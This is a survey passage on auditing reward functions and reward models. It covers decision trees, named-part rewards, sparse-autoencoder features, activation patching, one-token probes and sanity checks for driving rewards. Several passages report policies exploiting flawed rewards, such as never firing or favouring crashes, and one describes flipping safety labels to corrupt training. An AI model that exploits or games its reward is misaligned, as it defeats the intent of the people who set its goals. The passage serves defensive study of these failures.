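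Spreading credit evenly caused real failures of this kind. Bewley and Lecue gathered about 600 comparisons per task, roughly an hour's work, from 62 people. Policies trained on the resulting trees did well at landing a simulated spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but failed in a maze and in a task of driving a car to a goal. The car's tree sensibly gave its highest reward for being close to the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow strip around the starting position and, within the strip, sometimes rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so most of the successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead. The researchers read this tree after the policy had failed, so they already knew there was a fault to look for, which is easier than finding one that nobody suspects.

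For the follow-up, Bewley and colleagues changed stage 3 so that each split corrects as many wrongly predicted comparisons as possible. They tested the method on three aircraft-handling tasks, using 1,000 comparisons by a program that knew the true reward. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means doing as well as an agent with direct access to the true reward and 1 means doing as badly as random actions. The median regret on the three tasks was 0.120, 0.040 and 0.050 with trees, and 0.000, −0.030 and 0.014 with neural networks. The negative value means the agent did slightly better than with the true reward, possibly because the learned reward contained helpful shaping.

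The trees had only about 20 leaves. Their disadvantage was largest on the task with the simplest true reward, a linear function, which a tree has to approximate in steps. The disadvantage tended to be smaller with fewer or noisier comparisons. Bewley and colleagues suggest that it may also shrink as the true reward becomes more complicated, but they say this needs further experiments.

They also examined one tree with 17 leaves, learned for the task of chasing another aircraft. It used all four features of the true reward and had the correct altitude limit of 50, below which flying is heavily penalised. It also used some irrelevant features, and it missed the ideal following distance of 20, since the smallest distance in any of its tests was 43.3. The researchers could trace each reward to its evidence. One odd leaf was based on a single step of one rollout. The low reward for flying below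 the limit had much better support, because the rater had preferred the rollout that entered the neighbouring leaf in all 49 comparisons with rollouts that entered the low-reward leaf.

### Trees that take images

A test such as "altitude below 50" requires a list of meaningful features, which a camera image does not supply. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, let each test use all the pixels. Instead of sending an image left or right, a test gives it a probability of going left:

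p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the image, w is a learned weight for each pixel, b is a constant and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The reward is the average of the leaves' rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. With one test and leaf rewards of 0 and 1, an image with an 80 percent chance of reaching the second leaf gets a reward of 0.8. This average changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can train the whole tree on comparisons.

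After training, users can keep the blended reward or use only the reward of the most probable leaf. Only the second lets them trace a reward to a few decisions. To see what a test responds to, Kalra and Brown draw a heat map of its pixels or line up images from most to least likely to go left.

The method exposed a fault in a reward learned for CartPole, a task in which a cart must stay on a short track while balancing a pole. The training rollouts came from random actions, and the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the end of the track. The resulting tree had clear tests for the pole's angle but none for the cart's position. A policy trained on this tree scored the maximum of 200 from the usual starting point, but 7.7 when the cart started at the edge of the track. A policy trained on the true reward scored 172 from the edge. A neural network reward had the same fault, but a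 person could not have found it by reading the network. Kalra and Brown had set up the biased data themselves, though, so they already knew which fault to look for.

The next task was a grid of handwritten digits, in which the reward for entering a square was the digit shown there. For the digits 0 to 3, a tree with three tests was enough, and its heat maps were recognisable. One test, for example, separated 1s from 2s by the vertical stroke of the 1. For all ten digits, the researchers used a tree with 15 tests and found it hard to say exactly how it sorted the digits.

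Readable trees also lost performance on harder tasks. The table gives digit results as percentages of the best possible return, and game results as averages over the middle half of runs, using the better of two versions of each tree.

| Task | Most probable leaf | Blended leaves | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 3 | 95.3 | 98.1 | 99.5 |
| Digits 0 to 9 | 92.9 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| Breakout | 16.6 | 29.3 | 48.9 |
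| Beam Rider | 64.1 | 94.9 | 254.9 |

Kalra and Brown suspect that the most probable leaf gives too sparse a signal to learn from. Shaping often helps training but makes a reward harder to read.

The best evidence for readable rewards comes from the same experiment. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the tree gave a reward of 1 when the player was about to hit an enemy ship and 0 once the ship had been destroyed. The screen flashes yellow when a ship explodes, but also when the player loses a life. Kalra and Brown noticed this before they trained any policy. The policies they then trained moved to one end of the screen and never fired. Policies trained on the neural network reward did the same, but the researchers found that fault only by training them.

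### Rewards split into named parts

Many hand-written rewards are already sums of parts, such as a landing bonus and a fuel penalty, but agents usually receive only the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train an agent to predict the long-run total of each part separately. To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, they subtract the second action's predictions from the first's, part by part. Suppose firing an engine is predicted to earn 6 more than the alternative for speed and 3 more for position, but 4 less for fuel and 1 less for stability. The advantage for speed alone outweighs the combined disadvantage of 5, so the shortest sufficient explanation is "speed".

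In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft game, this analysis showed that the shaping terms for speed and distance drove almost all decisions. The reward for avoiding a crash hardly mattered, even close to the ground. Such explanations can mislead if the parts are learned independently, as in an earlier method. In one gridworld, the agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. It predicted its reward for gold as if it would collect gold later, and its reward for treasure as if it would take the treasure, but it could not do both. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by basing every prediction on the same future actions, the ones with the highest total reward.

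Language models need rewards for qualities that nobody can write as a formula. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, a reward model that gives each answer 19 named scores, including helpfulness, correctness and safety. A language model converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and a linear layer, fitted to ratings from eight data sets, converts the list into scores. A small gating network looks only at the prompt and decides how much each score counts:

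R = g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + g₁₉r₁₉

The weights g are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose a refusal scores 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, while a full answer scores 0.1 and 0.9. If the request is dangerous and the weights are 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, the refusal has the higher weighted total, 0.76 to 0.26. With the weights reversed, the full answer has the higher total, 0.74 to 0.34.

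ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a static test, compared with 83.6 for the single-score reward model whose language network it reused and 89.3 for a model more than forty times larger. Splitting the reward therefore did not reduce accuracy on this test, although the additional ratings may explain part of the gain. But only the last stage is readable, so a user still needs tools for opaque networks, such as those in *reward-lens* (2026), to find out why an answer got a high helpfulness score.

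### Rewards written as code

A reward can also be a short computer program. In *Eureka* (2023), a language model reads the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then writes several candidate reward functions. The system trains a policy on each one, scores the policies with a separate measure of success, and gives the model feedback on the best candidate before it writes the next batch. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), the resulting rewards were as good as those of human experts in 83 percent of 29 environments.

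Researchers disagree about how readable such programs are. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, calls them relatively interpretable and easy to modify, while *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) finds that Eureka's rewards aren't interpretable or clearly divided into parts. Eureka selects programs by their results, so nobody has to read them. It also needs a measure of success in advance, which people usually lack when they learn a reward. *RDA* (2026) points out that programs with different faults can get similar scores, in which case the scores don't show what to fix.

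The survey notes that a readable program can be precise but still misaligned if the variables available to it omit something important. In *medR* (2026), a reward that GPT-5 wrote for treating sepsis led to a score of 0.73 for survival but only 0.50 for competence, which the researchers interpret as a sign of inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment. Most of these methods also rely on exact information from a simulator. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) adapts the idea to real robots. A language model proposes a formula for progress based on how things move in the camera image, and an optimiser fits the formula's constants to a few demonstrations.

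### A weighted sum of features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, wanted a reward with named parts without paying people to rate each one. Their reward model, SARM, uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents another network's internal activity as a few active features, many of which people can name. An unrelated robotics method is also called SARM.

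The researchers first trained the autoencoder on activity from the middle layer of a language model, recorded at the end of each of 50 million text sequences. They then removed all the later layers, froze the part of the autoencoder that computes the features, and trained the earlier layers and a final set of weights on 80,000 preference comparisons. The reward is

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

where z is how active a feature is and w is its weight. A feature labelled "calculations and programming" has a weight of +0.000801, and one labelled "harmful actions and advice" has −0.000877. The table gives overall scores on RewardBench 2, a newer static test.

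| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SARM, from an 8-billion-parameter model | 4.3 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | not public | 72.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.5 | 71.8 |
| SARM with an untrained autoencoder | 4.3 | 68.4 |
| ArmoRM | 7.5 | 66.5 |
| SARM, from a 3-billion-parameter model | 2.7 | 64.2 |

The comparison with Skywork is the most informative because, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), both models learned from the same 80,000 comparisons. SARM scored higher with fewer parameters, so its readable form did not reduce accuracy here. But SARM requires training a new reward model, as *SteerRM* (2026) notes, whereas other researchers apply sparse autoencoders to existing ones.

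SARM is much harder to read than a 20-leaf tree. The larger version has 65,536 features, up to 192 of which contribute to each score. Zhang and colleagues considered it infeasible to interpret them by hand, so they had GPT-4o label each feature from passages that activate it. The score is exactly the sum of the features' contributions, but the labels are explanations added after training and can be wrong in the same way as a heat map.

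### Whether the names can be trusted

Some of SARM's labels fit their features only loosely. The "ethical considerations" feature activates on a stock offer to answer further questions, and the "derogatory and offensive" feature on advice to live frugally and use aliases. In *SparseRM* (2025), a related reward model, only four of the ten main features for judging truthfulness were directly about whether statements are correct, and another was about concluding or summarising statements. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes how such mismatches can arise. In its data, the examples of good reasoning were also longer than the bad ones, so a feature that separates the two may respond to how complete a solution is.

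Human-chosen names have similar problems. Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's scores were highly correlated with verbosity, so a high "helpfulness" score could partly reflect length. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, choosing the multiple that brought the correlation to zero on one reference data set, but the correlation could return on other kinds of answers. The meaning of a name also depends on who gave the ratings. ArmoRM has two helpfulness scores, one learned from human raters and one from GPT-4, because the two followed different instructions.

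Raters may not judge each quality separately either. In a halo effect, a good overall impression raises the ratings for every trait. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in essay scoring as the correlation between trait ratings that remains after accounting for essay quality. The median for language models was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another, while human raters ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. Without trait ratings, the qualities can still be mixed together. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) found that comparisons can determine three objectives only up to a rotation, so each recovered objective may be a blend of the true ones.

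Defenders reply that a named part can at least be tested. Zhang and colleagues increased the weight of a safety feature, which raised the scores of good answers to safety prompts and left other scores largely unchanged. This confirms that the feature matters mainly where its label suggests, but not that the label is complete. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) tries to get better labels with less work by asking people only for the ratings that should be most informative. A fixed list of qualities may still omit something that matters, so such models often trade accuracy for readability, according to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026).

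*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a process that begins by defining what each part of the reward means. The process helps a user break a task into basic objectives, find measurable outcomes for each one, and choose a small set of outcomes that represents the causes of success. It then uses the user's preferences to set the weights. A part defined as a measured outcome, such as the number of collisions, is harder to misread than a learned score for "safety", but this approach works only for goals that people can measure.

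## Looking inside large neural reward models

Most language reward models are ordinary neural networks without named parts, and an auditor who receives one usually cannot rebuild it in a readable form. The last step of such a network is simple, though. The network turns the prompt and answer into a list of several thousand numbers, h, and computes the score as

r = w · h + b

Here w is a fixed list of weights, b is a constant, and w · h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. A language model that writes text gives a probability to each of many thousands of possible next words, so a researcher must first choose which to explain. A reward model has a single output and a single direction, w, that raises it. Its training data also consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, which makes controlled comparisons easy.

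### Splitting a score into contributions

The list h is a sum. The network keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and every layer adds to that list twice. An attention component adds information from other tokens, and an MLP component adds the result of processing each token separately. The score depends on the final token's list, so multiplying each addition by w splits the score into one contribution per component.

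Mohammed Suhail Nadaf built the toolkit *reward-lens*, released in April 2026, around this fact. One tool multiplies the running list by w after every layer, for both answers in a pair, and finds the layer where the gap between the two results first reaches half its final size. Nadaf tried it on about 695 pairs from RewardBench with two 32-layer models, Skywork and ArmoRM. In Skywork the gap reached half its final size about 90 percent of the way through the network, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. In ArmoRM the category averages ranged from 64 to 78 percent, and individual pairs varied much more than in Skywork. The ArmoRM figures are approximate because the tool uses a plain average of the model's 19 scores, while the model weights them differently for each prompt.

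A second tool, component attribution, lists the contributions of all 64 components. The last MLP's contribution was among the ten largest in at least 192 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness in both models. From this result alone, a reader would conclude that the last few layers produce the reward.

### Why a large contribution may not be a cause

Researchers can test that conclusion with activation patching. They run the network on the better answer but replace one component's output with the output it gave on the worse answer. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and the fall in the score shows how much the score depended on that component.

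A toy network with three components shows how the two measures can disagree. Let w = (1, 2) and b = 0. Component A detects correct answers, and B and C both read its signal. C also acts as a backup for B. When A's signal is present, C writes (1, 0) if B's signal is present too and (2, 1) if B's is missing. On a wrong answer, all three components write (0, 0).

| Component | Output on the correct answer | Contribution to the score | Fall in the score after patching |
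|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 4 |
| B | (1, 1) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 |
| C | (1, 0) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |

The correct answer scores 4. Attribution ranks B first and A last. Patching reverses that order because B and C output nothing when A is removed, whereas C compensates fully when B is removed.

Nadaf compared the two rankings in the real models, using one preference pair each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. The table shows rank correlations across the 64 components, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

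| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the largest contributions came from the last three MLPs, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but patching these MLPs had almost no effect. The largest patching effects, 30.31 and 11.53 points, came from the first two MLPs, whose contributions were unremarkable.

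The experiment used only one pair per dimension, so these numbers describe particular answers, not the models in general. They are also sensitive to single components. On ArmoRM's correctness pair, the rank correlation was +0.125, but an ordinary correlation, which also uses the sizes of the effects, was +0.42. The experiment is good evidence that attribution can fail to identify causes, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

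Nadaf's explanation is redundancy. Other paths through the network can compensate for a missing late component, as C does for B, but nothing later can restore what an early component failed to supply. This fits the early layers well but the last MLP less well. Only a rescaling step and the readout come after the last MLP, so no later component can compensate for it, and replacing its output at the final token should change the score by roughly the amount that attribution gives. The patching procedure may explain part of the discrepancy. When two answers differ in length, the toolkit copies activity only for the positions that both have. If the better answer is longer, its final token keeps its original activity, so patching the last MLP cannot change the score.

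*reward-lens* recommends exploring with attribution and then confirming important claims by patching. This protects an auditor from blaming the wrong component, but the auditor could still overlook an important one that attribution ranks low, since it may never be patched. Patching everything is safer but slower. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it takes about 30 minutes per pair of answers on one high-end processor, compared with 10 seconds for attribution, so 200 pairs would take about 100 hours. Another weakness of patching is that mixing activity from two answers can put the network in a state that no real answer would produce.

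### Directions that stand for concepts

Single components rarely have an obvious meaning, so researchers also look for directions in h that correspond to concepts. They collect answers with and without some quality, such as a confident tone, and subtract one group's average h from the other's. The cosine between this direction and w ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the concept aligns with reward.

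Nadaf extracted six such directions and added increasing amounts of each to the network's activity. In Skywork, agreement had the highest cosine, 0.340, and adding one unit of it raised the score by about 1 point. In ArmoRM, no cosine exceeded 0.080. Skywork's score rose linearly for every concept, with a slope about 2.9 times that concept's cosine. Nadaf takes the linear rise as a strong signal that the model represents agreement as a direction, but a linear readout would produce this pattern for almost any direction added near the end of the network.

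The names are also doubtful, because adding either confidence or hedging raised Skywork's score even though the two are opposites. In the toolkit's separate bias probes, which compare two versions of an answer, Skywork appeared to penalise a confident tone. These results are inconclusive because the probes used only one to three pairs per bias, while the documentation recommends at least 30.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested concept directions on larger data sets and five reward models. They removed each direction, p, scaled to length 1, from the final activity:

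h′ = h − (p · h)p

With a linear readout, removing a concept's direction from the activations has the same effect as removing the concept's share from the weight vector w. One experiment paired each mathematics question with a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a correct answer nearly three times as long. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them so much that they more often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Removing the length direction reduced both faults. All five models also preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Removing the hedging direction made each model prefer direct answers on questions it had judged correctly and hedged answers on those it had judged wrongly.

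The same treatment worked for a bias towards answers in certain positions. It did not work well for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or for a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that these biases are entangled with signs of real quality, so removing one direction tends to redirect the bias instead of eliminating it.

### Safety features in SAFER

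A direction requires the researcher to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder instead produces thousands of candidate features, which the researcher then has to interpret. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons concerned with safety. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on activity from three quarters of the way through each network. To find the features that matter for safety, they scored each one by

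s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where h⁺ is the feature's total activity in preferred answers, h⁻ is its total in rejected answers, and C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. With totals of 300 and 100 and C = 100, the score is 200 / 500 = 0.4. The constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the highest-scoring features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that received the top rating. In a check on 500 random features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80 percent of the time and never differed by more than 2 points out of 5.

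In the main test, the researchers used the features to corrupt the training data. They ranked comparisons by how strongly the 32 features marked the preferred answer as safer, reversed the labels of the top 5 percent, and trained new reward models. The table gives the results on RewardBench.

| Basis for choosing the labels to reverse | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
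| None reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Chance | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Only reversing the comparisons selected with the features damaged safety while leaving ordinary chat intact. When GPT-4o-mini scored the comparisons directly, reversing the ones it selected left the smaller model's safety score at 91.9, so the features provided information that GPT-4o-mini's scores did not. The features were less useful for improving safety, because removing the 4 percent of comparisons with the lowest feature scores raised safety scores only to 94.2 and 96.5, gains of less than 2 points.

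These experiments show that the features pick out comparisons that teach safety, but not that the finished reward model relies on them when it scores an answer. Shi and colleagues tested that more directly by multiplying one feature's activity by five. Preferred answers gained an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 points in 20 chat pairs. This is the right kind of evidence, but it covers only one feature and 40 pairs.

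Some labels would also mislead a reader about a feature's effect. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that promotes harm, but its score of +0.59 means it was more active in the preferred answers. This may be because a model often names the harm when it refuses to help with it. A sparse decomposition does not by itself determine what each feature stands for, so *BiasReducer* (2026) rewrites answers to be longer or shorter and observes whether a feature becomes more or less active.

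### Switching features off

*SteerRM* goes further by removing features from trained reward models. It compared two versions of 500 answers, one with headings, bullet points and bold type and one in plain text, to find the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to formatting. It then set these features to zero in six reward models. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on test pairs in which the wrong answer had the better formatting. It fell by 5.1 points when the correct answer had the better formatting, as expected if the models had been relying on formatting. When the formatting was equal, accuracy fell by only 1 point.

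Most of the formatting features were in the first three layers after the input layer, where attribution shows little. Features found in one model also worked in others built on the same language model, though less cleanly. In one of these other models, accuracy on the hardest pairs rose from 33.9 to 62.3 percent, while overall accuracy fell from 66.5 to 60.0 percent.

The researchers also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers, without an autoencoder. Overall accuracy dropped to between 48 and 60 percent, close to guessing, and they concluded that sparse features are necessary. That conclusion may be too broad, because Fein and colleagues removed a single direction without significantly reducing accuracy on RewardBench 2. However, they removed only as much of the direction as each answer contained, and only at the end of the network, while the failed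 method subtracted the same amount from every answer at several layers.

### Scoring every one-token answer

All these methods begin with a hypothesis or a set of examples, so they can miss a bias that nobody thought to look for. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by having ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to a short question. That meant about 128,000 answers for models built on Meta's Llama and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. The first question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

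Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The Gemma-based model put forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The Llama-based model put "freedom" first. Its lowest-ranked entries were mostly fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" was second from the bottom. The researchers suspect that words for minority groups appear mainly in rejected answers in the training data, so that models learn to penalise the words themselves.

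The team measured disagreement by having the models rank more than 7,000 people, things and concepts from a website where visitors choose between pairs of them. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the visitors. Ignoring ties, two models ordered about 78 percent of pairs the same way on average, and a model and the visitors about 65 percent. Nine of the ten models were in the top twenty on RewardBench, so models that score high on that test can still differ widely in what they reward. The gap between models and people is harder to interpret, because the site's visitors are not a representative sample.

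The wording of the question also mattered. When it asked for the best thing, the models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the average pattern reversed, although only five of the ten models showed the reversal. Many tokens scored poorly on both questions, and a few, such as "depends", scored well on both. Christian and colleagues point out that raters normally choose the better of two answers, which may leave reward models insensitive to differences among bad ones.

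Common words tended to score higher than rare ones in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". This could be because positive words are more common in English. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect appeared in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The preference for common words is therefore well supported for "worst" but only weakly supported for "best".

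One-token answers are much shorter than the paragraphs that reward models normally score. The team also searched for high- and low-scoring sequences of several tokens and found similar patterns, but did not test them formally. It is still unclear how much these preferences affect a language model during training.

### Values inherited from the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up on the contrast between "love" and "freedom". They tested the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question and compared the ranks of words about individual achievement, such as "success", with those of words about relationships, such as "friends". Llama-based models ranked the achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, and the relationship words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing.

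Developers usually make a reward model by taking a trained language model and replacing its output layer with one that produces a single score. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma differ in how they score words such as "freedom" and "love". The same difference appears in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models gave to these words, before any training on instructions or preferences. In all 21 pairings of a Llama and a Gemma model, a measure of how much more the Llama model favoured a word was higher for "freedom" than for "love".

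They then trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models, but that was not enough for reward models built on a third language model, Qwen. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method was designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its preferences too.

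An auditor who checks only the preference data would therefore miss one source of a reward model's values. Christian and colleagues identify that source by comparing outputs. They say that learning how the values pass from one model to the other will require tools that examine the network itself.

### What an inspection can establish

An intervention inside a network can show that a feature or direction changes the scores of the tested answers, but not that the reward has no other faults. The documentation of *reward-lens* warns that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Finding a fault in the scores also doesn't show whether a policy would find and exploit it. To test this directly, Nadaf proposes leaving one quality out of a reward model's evaluation, using *reward-lens* to predict which quality a policy will sacrifice, and then training a policy to check the prediction. Nadaf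 had not yet run that experiment when *reward-lens* was released.

Lack of access also limits these methods. Patching, concept directions and sparse autoencoders all need the model's weights, while token search needs only its scores. Leading companies could run all these checks on the reward models they use in training, but outsiders cannot get the weights and usually cannot get the scores either. These studies used open reward models with at most 27 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to the reward models behind the most widely used AI systems.

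## Testing a reward on cases where the right answer is known

An auditor can test a reward function without understanding how it computes its scores. The auditor needs only the scores and some cases whose correct order is beyond dispute. For example, a reward function that scores a car crash above a safe trip is wrong. An auditor who instead reads the function or traces its computation must understand it well enough to recognise a fault.

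### Eight sanity checks

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight checks and applied them to published rewards for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications and studied ten of them closely, asking the researchers for details the publications left out. Failing any of the first four checks reveals a fault, while failing one of the last four is a warning.

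| Check | What the tester asks | Example or finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of a result, with no guarantee that this is harmless? | 13 of 19 publications used shaping, such as a penalty for changing lanes |
| Preference orderings | Does the reward rank two rollouts as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards failed |
| Indifference points | How much risk does the reward make worthwhile? | All 9 rewards allowed too much |
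| Loopholes | Does the reward encourage bad behaviour seen in trained policies? | Racing cars stuck to the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | Does the reward omit a result that people care about? | Ignoring passengers' comfort permits harsh acceleration |
| Redundant attributes | Does the reward count one result twice? | Penalties for collisions and for repair costs both count damage to the car |
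| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the agent behaved well? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
| Incomplete description | Do the researchers state the whole problem, including when an episode ends? | Only 1 of 10 publications did |

Shaping is safe if it uses a method such as potential shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged. None of the eight closely studied publications that used shaping discussed such a guarantee. A penalty for changing lanes could discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Designing a reward by trial and error is risky because the reward may work only with the algorithm and training time used during the adjustments.

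### Crashing, staying parked and arriving

To check preference orderings, Knox and colleagues compared a rollout in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten rewards they studied closely, and seven of those nine gave the rollout with the crash a higher return.

One of the seven rewards came with CARLA, a driving simulator. This reward gave 1 point per metre of progress and deducted only 0.00002 points for destroying the car. On a 1-kilometre route, staying parked scored 0, crashing halfway scored 501 and arriving scored 1,003. A car would still score highest by arriving safely, but even a car that was certain to crash halfway would score more by setting off than by staying parked.

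The check of indifference points measures how much risk a reward makes worthwhile. Let A be the crash, B staying parked and C arriving, and let G be the return. The indifference point is the probability p of arriving at which driving and staying parked have equal value:

G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

Rearranging gives p = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A)). In an example by Knox and colleagues, a crash earns −10, staying parked −5 and arriving 10, so p = 5/20 = 0.25. Driving is therefore worthwhile whenever more than one trip in four succeeds. At the indifference point, a car completes one trip for every three crashes, or 0.83 kilometres per crash if the route is 1 kilometre long. To require 9,999 successful trips per crash without changing the other two returns, the designer would have to lower the crash return from −10 to about −150,000.

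The two rewards that had passed the previous check did badly on this one. The first, for crossing an intersection, gave −10.1 for a crash, −1 for staying parked and 0.8 for arriving. Its indifference point was 0.83, which on a 20-metre route means one crash every 0.11 kilometres. The second, for driving through a crowd, was stricter but still allowed about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that, and none of the nine rewards required safer driving than theirs.

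The returns are estimates that depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and they ignore discounting, which nearly all the publications used in training. But modest errors in the estimates could not explain a 2,000-fold gap. Also, one of the seven rewards that failed the first comparison was for a racing video game, where crashes hurt nobody.

A designer might defend a small crash penalty by arguing that a large one would teach an untrained policy never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest instead starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or gradually raising the penalty to its true value during training.

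The loophole check starts from bad behaviour that a policy has already shown, such as driving in circles to collect points for progress. The tester changes the rollout just enough to remove the bad behaviour and compares the returns of the original and edited versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving rewards, perhaps because the designers had removed them by trial and error.

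### Applying the checks to learned rewards

Most of these driving rewards were written by hand, but Knox and colleagues say the checks can also partly evaluate learned rewards. Comparing orderings and indifference points is easiest, because it requires only the returns of complete rollouts. Multiplying a reward by a positive number changes neither result, so the arbitrary scale of a learned reward is not a problem.

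An arbitrary constant is more troublesome because comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine whether a reward should be, say, 0.1 higher at every step. Adding 0.1 per step raises the return of a 300-step crash by 30 and that of a 1,200-step stay in the parking space by 120, which could reverse their order. The tester should therefore use the exact reward that the policy will train on, including any rescaling. The checks for missing and redundant attributes are harder to apply to a neural network because it has no list of attributes to read.

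### Certifying a reward with a few questions

A reward can pass a handful of checks and still be wrong. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) worked out when a short test can prove that a reward is right. They call a robot aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward. The main assumptions are that the robot is rational, meaning it takes only actions that are best under its own reward, and that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features.

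A program builds the test from the human's reward. In each state, it compares every best action with every worse one, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards. Each comparison gives an inequality that the robot's reward weights must satisfy, and the program discards inequalities that follow from the others. If the weights satisfy the remaining inequalities, every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward is also optimal under the human's.

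The corridor from the first section, with positions A and B and a goal G, shows how this works. Suppose the robot's reward gives g for entering the goal and s for each step spent staying put. The human wants it to advance at once, and the discount rate is 0.9. Advancing must beat staying for one step and then advancing:

- At A: 0.9g > s + 0.81g
- At B: g > s + 0.9g

| g | s | At A | At B | Result |
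|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 90 > 81 | 100 > 90 | Pass |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.9 < 0.905 | 1 > 0.995 | Fail |
| −1 | −0.5 | −0.9 > −1.31 | −1 > −1.4 | Pass |
| 0 | 0 | 0 = 0 | 0 = 0 | Fail |

The robot in the second row would wait at A forever, because the small bonuses for staying add up to 0.95 and going to the goal is worth only 0.9. The third reward penalises reaching the goal, but it penalises waiting even more, so it passes the test and is aligned in this corridor. If someone added an exit at A that ended the episode with a reward of 0, the robot would leave through it. The certificate therefore applies only to the environment for which the program built the test.

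Brown and colleagues show that a tester can check a robot's reward without reading the robot's weights, by using the rewards of individual states, the robot's estimates of long-run value or its choices between rollouts. In a gridworld with a goal, ordinary ground and water, two choices between rollouts were enough. One checked that the robot would rather finish than cross more ground, and the other that it would rather cross ground than water.

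No finite number of test questions can prove that a robot is aligned if the tester sees only its actions and knows nothing else about its policy. A robot that acts at random, with an even chance of choosing correctly each time, will pass all ten questions of a test about once in 1,024 attempts. Adding questions makes this less likely but never impossible.

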